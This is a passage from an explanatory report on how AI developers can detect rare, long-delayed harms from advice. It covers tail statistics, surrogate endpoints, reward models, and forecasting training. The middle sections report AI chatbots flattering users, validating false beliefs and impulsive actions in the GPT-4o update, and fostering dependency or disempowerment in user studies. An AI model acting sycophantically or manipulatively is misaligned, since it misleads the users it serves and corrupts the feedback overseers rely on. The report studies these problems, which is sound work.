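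Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, also start from a pretrained model's samples, but they move all of them. Their loss has two parts:

distance between samples and data + λ × (difference in tail averages)²

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean size of the most extreme cases, such as the top 1%. An ordinary loss has little effect where data are sparse, so samples in the tail stop moving too early. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps pushing them until the tail averages agree.

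The researchers applied the method to seven pretrained models and four data sets, measuring both overall and tail error. The method reduced error in 55 of 56 comparisons, by an average factor of 14 for overall error and 9.8 for tail error. On daily flows at 64 points in the Ohio River basin, the factors were 9.5 and 5.4.

These gains still depend on having real extreme losses to match. The top 1% of 5,000 losses is only 50 numbers, and in a heavy tail one of them can account for much of their average.

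### Bringing in knowledge from outside the data

Giving extreme cases more weight does nothing if the training data contain none. In *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, Chang and Sapsis (2025) study models trained without extremes that fit well where data exist and badly where they don't. They prove that the distribution of such a model's predictions must differ from the true distribution by at least an amount that depends on the model's error on the extremes.

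Chang and Sapsis add a second source of information. The developer chooses a quantity whose large values indicate an extreme event, such as the highest rainfall in a region, and obtains its distribution from physical theory or from records that lack the inputs needed for training. Training then rewards the model both for fitting the observed cases and for producing predictions that match that distribution. They tested the method on five problems, including one with real rainfall data, and left all the extremes out of training.

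An AI developer could use insurance or court records in this way. If 0.4% of people in the records with losses above $10,000 went on to lose more than $110,000, the developer could train the model so that its predictions match that share. The records would not identify which users will have these larger losses, so the model would have to infer that from the milder cases. Chang and Sapsis also allow the developer to assume a distribution when none is available, but the predicted frequency is then only as accurate as the assumption.

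Sun and colleagues suggest instead using physics-based models to simulate very strong storms and adding the simulated storms to the training data. No comparable simulator exists for a user's finances or marriage.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Developers face the same statistical problem when a language model produces an output too rarely for tests to show it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but the failure would occur about 100 times in ten billion prompts from users.

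Jones and colleagues proposed a forecasting method in 2025. For each test prompt, the method converts the probability p that the model gives the unwanted output to a score, −log(−log p). It then plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it. This assumes that the tail of the converted scores has a shape parameter of 0.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a p above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies −log p by two thirds. If that pattern continues, the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a p of about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%.

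Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. A curved tail can push it in either direction, and a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test makes it too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method to forecast the highest probability, among real prompts marked as toxic, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case that they chose to illustrate a large error.

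They propose changing the language model to make the forecast more accurate. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly use a small set of prompts to forecast the worst scores in a large set, and train the model to reduce the error. In two artificial test settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3.

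Importance sampling estimates a rare probability without extrapolating. It draws outputs from an altered model that produces the rare output more often, then weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model, 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no instances of it. If the altered model raises that probability to 1 in 10, 500 samples will contain about 50 instances, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

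*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates made from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. It also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability being estimated by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the probability for a similar one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton) found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolating from a model's internal activations.

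All these methods need a person or program to recognise the unwanted output when it appears, so they can't count losses that occur years after the advice.

### When a different mechanism governs the tail

Extrapolation assumes that the process behind moderately large events also produces the largest ones. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) states this assumption for a method that learns the direction of extreme cases from moderately rare ones and calculates their size with a formula. Gupta and Deo warn that the method may fail when the mechanism changes with how extreme the events are, or when different groups of cases dominate at different levels.

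Suppose 99.9% of the users with losses above $10,000 borrowed too much, and their losses follow the formula with a shape of 0. The other 0.1% guaranteed a relative's business loan and always lose more than $110,000. The true share above $110,000 is then about 0.00105, which is 23 times the share the formula gives for the first group. There is a 95% chance that none of the developer's 50 cases involves a guarantee, in which case the fit would look good.

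A model can also overestimate how extreme events can get. If people can lose no more than the total of what they own and what they can borrow, a heavy-tailed curve fitted to moderate losses will predict some losses above that limit.

Delay makes a change of mechanism harder to notice. A user with a bad loan might pay a few thousand dollars in interest in the first year and lose their house in the fourth. The first year's records would contain only the interest payments, and no formula fitted to them would predict the size of the later loss.

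## Can an early judgement stand in for a late outcome?

A developer who can't wait five years to learn whether advice caused harm can train a model on an earlier measurement, such as user satisfaction. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measurement that replaces a later outcome. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, because a trial that waits for deaths takes much longer than one that measures blood pressure. Most reward models also rely on a surrogate, since a rating given moments after a reply stands in for the reply's effect on the user's life.

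### A good predictor can be a bad target

A surrogate obviously has to predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice argued that this isn't enough. *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out Prentice's definition: *Informed decision‐making* explains that a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. The key condition concerns the hazard:

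h(t | S, Z) = h(t | S)

Here S is the history of the surrogate up to time t, and Z is the treatment. Among people with the same surrogate history, the risk must not depend on the treatment, so the treatment's whole effect must pass through the surrogate. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and any treatment effect on the surrogate must change the average risk.

A well-known failure of a surrogate involved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppress those beats, and doctors in the 1980s prescribed them, reasonably expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomised 1,498 patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs. According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died over an average of ten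 months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected the heart in another way, probably by causing new and more dangerous rhythms, and the count of extra beats did not capture that effect. Without the placebo group, doctors might never have noticed, because some people always die after a heart attack and the additional deaths would have looked like deaths from the disease.

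Researchers often turn Prentice's definition into four statistical tests. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a paper on multiple sclerosis, lists them: the treatment significantly improves the true outcome, it significantly improves the surrogate, the two are correlated, and the treatment's effect on the true outcome stops being significant after adjusting for the surrogate. The last test is weak because the effect can lose significance in a small trial even when much of it bypasses the surrogate. The first test requires a trial that has already measured the late outcome, which the developer of an AI adviser lacks.

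The definition is also very hard to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls its main requirement probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A surrogate that meets the definition for one drug can still fail for another if the second drug has a side effect that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

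### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

A single early measurement will rarely capture a treatment's whole effect, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Their method uses two data sets. One contains past cases with early measurements S, background features X and the late outcome Y. The other is a new experiment in which S and X are available but Y is still years away. From the past cases, the researchers fit a model of the average late outcome:

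index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

The estimate is right under three assumptions. Treatment in the new experiment must be random, or as good as random given X. Among people with the same S and X, the treatment must have no further effect on Y, which is essentially Prentice's condition applied to all the early measurements together. And the relationship between S, X and Y must be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

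When an outcome is rare, using an early judgement can greatly reduce the number of users and the time needed to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the developer has followed 100,000 earlier users for five years. Of the 80,000 who said they were satisfied after two weeks, 40 came to harm (0.05%), and of the 20,000 who were dissatisfied, 60 did (0.3%). A new version of the adviser raises satisfaction from 80% to 90%, so the index predicts that the average risk will fall from 0.1% to 0.075%. If the developer knew the two groups' risks exactly, the predicted fall would be twice its standard error with only 100 users of each version. Measuring the same fall that precisely by counting harms would take about 112,000 users of each version, followed for five years.

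Now suppose that the new version pleases people by recommending larger loans, which doubles the risk for satisfied and dissatisfied users alike.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied after two weeks | 80% | 90% |
| Five-year risk predicted by the index | 0.1% | 0.075% |
| True five-year risk | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The index predicts a 25% fall in harm when the true change is a 50% rise. Satisfied users of the new version are still a sixth as likely to be harmed as dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction predicts harm about as well as it did before. This is the same problem as in CAST. A larger experiment would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

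Athey and colleagues tested their surrogate index on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. The programme had randomised its participants, and the researchers had nine years of employment records to check the index's predictions against. The index used employment in the first year and a half, and closely predicted the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The prediction's standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the actual nine-year outcomes, because the index leaves out variation in later employment unrelated to the programme.

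Average employment over nine years is fairly easy to predict, since it includes the first year and a half. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) uses the same programme to predict the effect on employment in the final year alone, which is harder. Assuming that the average effect over the first eight years would continue gave an estimate outside the confidence interval for the true effect. A surrogate index did better, and it was more accurate when it used eight years of early data instead of four, and when it included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment.

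The method did worse on Job Corps, a large American training programme for disadvantaged young people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tried to predict earnings and employment in the fourth year from those in the second and third. The standard index substantially underestimated the programme's benefits. Participants spend time in training instead of working, which lowers their early earnings. In ordinary data, low early earnings often reflect lower ability, which also lowers later earnings, so the index predicted low later earnings for people who were earning less because they were in training. Similarly, an AI adviser that sends someone to a debt counsellor could look bad if the first few meetings are unpleasant.

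Optimising even an imperfect index can work better than optimising the early measurement itself. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment at the *Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers to offer discounts. Choosing them by predicted effect on revenue over 18 months beat the newspaper's existing practice, but choosing them by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat it. A discount loses money at first, so a rule based on early revenue undervalues the subscribers who stay because of the discount.

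### The reward model as a surrogate

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual three-step method for training a language model on human judgements. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between replies to train a reward model, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The standard reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It assumes, following a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

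P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

averaged over all the comparisons. If 70% of raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Suppose that A recommends a larger loan than B, and that people who follow A are three times as likely to be bankrupt in five years. Call this consequence c. If raters can neither see nor foresee it, then

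P(A preferred | A, B, c) = P(A preferred | A, B)

The best score difference is the log-odds of the raters' choice, so c has no effect on it. Using a billion comparisons instead of a thousand would only estimate the same 0.85 more precisely. c would also have no effect on a critic trained to predict later reward if that reward is a rating.

The reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, which may well have learned that large loans lead to bankruptcy. Its score is typically a weighted sum of that model's features, and training sets each weight according to how well the feature predicts raters' choices. If raters ignore the risk of bankruptcy, the best weight for that risk is close to zero, however accurately the features represent it. The weight could even be positive if raters like confident replies, confident replies tend to recommend larger loans, and the features capture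 confidence only roughly. A high risk of bankruptcy would then help predict that raters will like the reply.

Raters' tastes can also protect users by accident, because someone who prefers careful replies will reward some caution whose benefits they never thought about. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including ways of pleasing raters that were uncommon when the developer collected the ratings. Each round of training therefore acts as a new treatment, and ratings that tracked users' welfare under the old model may no longer track it under the new one.

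*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how technology companies run experiments, calls the simplest kind of surrogate an "autosurrogate". This is the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, used to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. Using a standard reward model requires a stronger assumption, that approval now is a measure of a different outcome later. The surrogate index uses past cases to learn how early measurements relate to late ones. Ordinary preference training can't do this because it has no late measurements.

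### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why an update made its model more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates their effects, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

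The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Users' immediate approval is poor evidence that training worked when the model was trained partly to get that approval.

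OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would be an improvement, though long-term satisfaction is also a surrogate for whether people are better off. We also can't tell from the episode how well such a change would catch slow harms. People noticed the flattery within days because it was visible in the replies. If the update had instead produced advice that sounded balanced but went wrong after three years, it would have passed the same checks and no one would have withdrawn it.

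### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Anthropic has looked for the same conflict in ordinary conversations with its model, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: by distorting their beliefs about reality, by replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or by leading them to act against their own values. An example of the last is a user sending their partner a message Claude wrote and later regretting it.

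Anthropic's summary puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At such low rates, small classification errors can greatly distort the count. The first rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly marked just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but that doesn't rule out an error rate of this size.

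These cases also show only potential harm. Signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to return to the same conversation and say so.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. The share fell below average when there were signs that the user had already acted against their values or adopted the AI's value judgements, but stayed above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

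That last result is a problem for any method that relies on users' own ratings, however late it collects them, because people can report a harm only if they recognise it. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against them may still be grateful a year later to the chatbot that confirmed it.

The comparison isn't controlled. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more balanced reply. People who ask for validation might also give higher ratings in general.

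Sharma and colleagues came closer to a direct test with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best reply from samples of increasing size. If the reward model penalised disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies among those selected should have fallen as the samples grew, but it barely changed.

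The Bradley-Terry argument predicts roughly this result for a property that raters don't consistently reward or punish. The result is better than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would suggest, since a model trained only on those might have favoured the disempowering replies. However, the prompts were artificial, and the grading model sometimes gave very similar replies different grades, which could hide a modest effect.

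### Trials that last for weeks

Randomised trials avoid the problem that different people choose different conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They adjusted the model's internal activations to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user as a friend would.

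In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided such behaviour. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would have overestimated the later gap nearly threefold. People who had the relationship-seeking versions also felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than other participants'.

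Kirk and colleagues also estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot, one more person would come to want it more while liking it less. They call this a signal of dependency. The estimate relies on their own way of sorting people into four groups, and the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test), so it is better taken as a warning than as a measured rate of harm.

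People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging but no more helpful, and helpfulness ratings hardly changed over the month. This might suggest that developers could avoid the problem by asking raters about helpfulness instead of enjoyment.

A trial of sycophantic chatbots suggests that an early judgement can't stand in for a late outcome. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic version consistently found their chatbot more helpful than the other users found theirs, and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral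 version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

That difference is small, and it comes from a measure the researchers had planned as exploratory. They found no effect on how much time people spent with others. But the ratings of the chatbot were wrong in the same direction session after session, so repeating the question twelve times would not have corrected them. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

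*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust ratings from a single conversation, which make up most preference data. In the study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used personal information about the user and others did not. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on how many days people had used it than on whether it was personalised.

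Longer use doesn't always give clearer evidence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for how they had started. But people chose how long to use it, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

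All four trials measured things that almost everyone experiences to some degree, such as loneliness or satisfaction. Like the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, they were too small and too short to measure a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000.

### Asking again after two days

One remedy is to ask users to rate advice again after they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension called BITE that does this. When someone discusses a subject such as travel, shopping or a job application with a chatbot, BITE prompts them to rate the reply and then monitors their email. If a message arrives on the same subject and shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a discussion of holidays, BITE shows them the original reply and prompts them to rate it again.

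Eight people used ChatGPT for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in eight. Ratings of relevance, accuracy and clarity also fell more often than they rose, and all 15 changes in perceived harmfulness were increases. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

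Only the change in trust was statistically significant, at p = 0.045. With five separate tests, there would be roughly a 21% chance of at least one result that strong even if nothing had changed. More than two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework, and eight people can't represent users in general. The study shows that developers could collect such data, but it provides little evidence of how often people change their minds.

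A rating after two days is probably a better surrogate than one after two minutes, because some consequences have appeared by then. The user may know that a recipe failed or a hotel was full, though a bad loan taken on the same day still looks fine. Waiting longer would catch more, but people forget what the chatbot told them, and fewer reply. BITE also depends on an email to prompt the question, so it misses problems that produce no email, such as a slowly worsening marriage. RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) avoids the wait by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge.

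### What raters and written rules can add

Raters can often foresee late outcomes, because they know a lot about long-term consequences and developers can tell them what to look for. For example, an experienced debt counsellor who compares two replies will reject the one that recommends borrowing from a loan shark, knowing that it is dangerous. The label then reflects a harm that the counsellor foresaw, without anyone having to wait years to observe it.

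Written principles do the same thing on a larger scale. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often train on both human ratings and synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions. A rule such as "warn people about high-interest debt" can change the preferred reply in thousands of comparisons. Preference training then rewards the model for using what it learned about debt in pretraining, even if the data includes no users who were harmed. For harms that experts already understand, this is probably the best method available, and much cheaper than any follow-up study.

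A rule still has to influence training. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. Other reward signals outweighed the rule, and no test before release checked whether the model followed it.

Rules and raters are also better at identifying a danger than at measuring it. Two sensible replies about a mortgage might carry five-year risks of 0.1% and 0.3%, and no rater could tell which was riskier by reading them. Even a rater who knew the figures would have trouble expressing them, because a comparison records only which reply the rater preferred. A reply that avoids ruin can get the same label as one that is slightly more polite. The reward model learns how often raters agree, which is a poor guide to how much the difference between two replies matters.

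Experts can only write down what they know, and in 1960 they did not know that DES was dangerous. The heart drugs are a worse case, because the experts had a theory that was wrong. In 1985, most cardiologists comparing two treatment plans for a patient with frequent extra heartbeats would probably have preferred the plan that suppressed them, and a written rule would have called for the same choice.

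## Does training on resolved events improve a language model's foresight?

Developers can train a language model on events whose outcomes are already known, and reward it based on how well its probabilities match those outcomes instead of relying on what raters and experts expect. Forecasting is the most direct test of task-specific training for language models, because researchers can score the same pretrained model before and after the training.

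Training on resolved events generally improves a language model's forecasts, often by enough for a small model to match a much larger one. But most of the forecasting questions resolve within weeks or months and few concern rare events, so the results are weak evidence that this training would help a model predict a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 several years later.

### How old news becomes training data

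A language model's training data end at some date, so an event from the following month is in the past for researchers but in the future for the model. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question they picked a random date before it closed and retrieved news headlines from before that date. A model with 14 billion parameters read the question and the headlines, reasoned in writing and gave a probability p. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score:

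−(p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the reasoning behind the better forecasts.

If the event's true probability is t, the expected Brier score is

t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The t(1 − t) term is the same for every forecast, and the rest of the expected score is zero only when the forecast p equals the true probability t. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only the correct forecast gets the lowest expected score.

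Developers can train a model on resolved events without waiting for outcomes, but each question must have resolved after the model's training data ends. To train on five-year outcomes, a developer would need a model whose data ended at least five years ago. Such a model would be far weaker than current ones, unless the developer trained a new one only on old text.

### The Brier score for a 1-in-1,000 event

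Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.001. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.001, and the correct forecast has one of 0.000999, a difference of 0.000001. Forecasting 30% when the true probability is 40% worsens the expected score by 0.01, ten thousand times as much, so improvements on ordinary questions will affect the score far more than anything the model could learn about rare risks.

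When events are very rare, training on their actual outcomes will often reward the wrong forecast. In a set of 100 questions about such events, usually none of the events will have happened, and a forecast of 0 then earns the highest possible reward on every question.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows how much worse each error scores, on average, than the correct forecast.

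| True probability | Forecast | Cost, Brier score | Cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

The logarithmic score penalizes a tenfold underestimate of the rare risk about a sixteenth as much as the ordinary error, while the Brier score penalizes it about 1/12,000 as much. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for rare harms, but it can't make up for a lack of events. If the true risk is 0.1%, a test would need about 11,000 such questions for a forecaster who says 0.1% to beat one who says 0.01% by twice the standard error of the difference. With the Brier score, it would need about 20,000.

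The infinite penalty also causes practical problems. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used the logarithmic score but limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. Every forecast from 0 to 0.001 therefore receives the same reward, so training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 article written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because its penalties are bounded.

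The Brier score's weakness near zero also affects questions with many possible answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained models to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state their confidence. Under the paper's version of the Brier score, a correct answer given with 2% confidence earns 0.04 out of 1. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The same bonus wouldn't help with a rare harm, because "no harm" is nearly always the correct answer.

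### Why forecasts drift to 0 and 1

A proper score can still produce bad forecasts if the training method distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that standard GRPO pushes models towards overconfident forecasts because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the target probability, towards which such training moves a model's forecast. For a yes-or-no question where the attempts give similar forecasts, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true probability is 40% and the model already says 40%, both odds are 2/3, so the target odds are 4/9, a probability of about 31%. Once the model says 31%, the target falls to 23%. Forecasts drift in this way towards 0 for any event with a true probability below one half, and towards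 1 for any event above it.

This happened in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's output described the chance as "almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000.

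Most later studies leave the division out, which fixes the drift but does nothing about the tiny rewards for getting rare events right.

### Results before and after training

The table compares four training runs. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies. Lower is better for both measures.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | Brier score | Calibration error | Brier score of an untuned rival |
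|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 14 billion | 110,000 | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.202 (OpenAI o1) |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | 2,113 | – → 0.254 | 0.185 → 0.128 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 | 0.731 → 0.626 | – | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

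The 2025 result combines seven runs of a model that also trained on 100,000 automatically written questions. Ye and colleagues used questions with several possible answers and summed the errors over all the answers, so their scores are higher. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771.

Two other training runs used different measures. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, plus 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus. After training, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where forecasts of 50% score 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best untuned models.

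Some of these gains came from models that forecast very poorly before training. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the model in *Future-as-Label* scored 0.247 on its Metaculus test before training. In one Metaculus tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions resolved "yes". If the questions in the *Future-as-Label* test had the same base rate, a forecaster who answered 18.8% every time would have scored 0.153, better than the trained model.

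Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Your Own Research* that their model beat every frontier model they tested. But its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 also did slightly worse than 0.25. The market price, which the researchers hid from the models, scored 0.189. The test was hard because the researchers deliberately picked uncertain questions, but a near-tie at this level is poor evidence of foresight in either model.

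### What the model already knew

Training could improve a forecaster by helping it find better evidence, by improving its judgement of that evidence, or just by making it less overconfident. Ye and colleagues separated these effects by giving different models the same sets of articles. Articles that the trained model had found improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original.

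More than half of that 0.06 improvement appeared when the models had no articles. The original model then scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability, while the trained model scored 0.765. Training had probably taught the model mainly not to be confident without a reason. Reduced overconfidence can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the full system also picked the right answer in 50.5% of cases, up from 41.6%.

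Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give more direct evidence about pretrained features. They trained small probes to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether its answer to a forecasting question would turn out right. One of the models was GLM-4.5-Air, which Ye and colleagues also started from. With that model's weights unchanged, a probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. Calibration error was 0.102 for the probe and 0.255 for the stated confidence.

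In a smaller model already trained for forecasting, the probe and the stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. This suggests that outcome training partly teaches a model to state confidence that reflects information already in its features. The probes also had to be trained on outcomes, from about 3,900 questions for GLM-4.5-Air, but fitting a probe takes much less computation than retraining a model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparisons between outcome training and a separate calibrator with the same data, model and computing budget. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement requires changing the model's weights.

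Access to recent information seems to matter at least as much as training. Mantic's model, trained without a research report on each question, never scored as high as the untrained model did with one.

### Keeping the answer out of the question

The reliability of these results depends on how well the researchers prevented leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. If the pretraining data include the outcome, the model can recall it instead of predicting it. Ye and colleagues therefore used only events that occurred after the public release of their base model.

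Search is harder to control, because websites update old articles and search engines rank pages using what people know now. Chandak, Goel and colleagues searched only fixed monthly news archives, up to a month before each question resolved. Afifi and colleagues let their model search the live web, but blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages dated after the cutoff and had another language model check each remaining result. Live search makes the model's research more realistic but gives later information more chances to leak in.

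A training question can also reveal its own answer. Over 40% of the automatically written questions that Chandak, Goel and colleagues had selected contained the answer. Training on the questions without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

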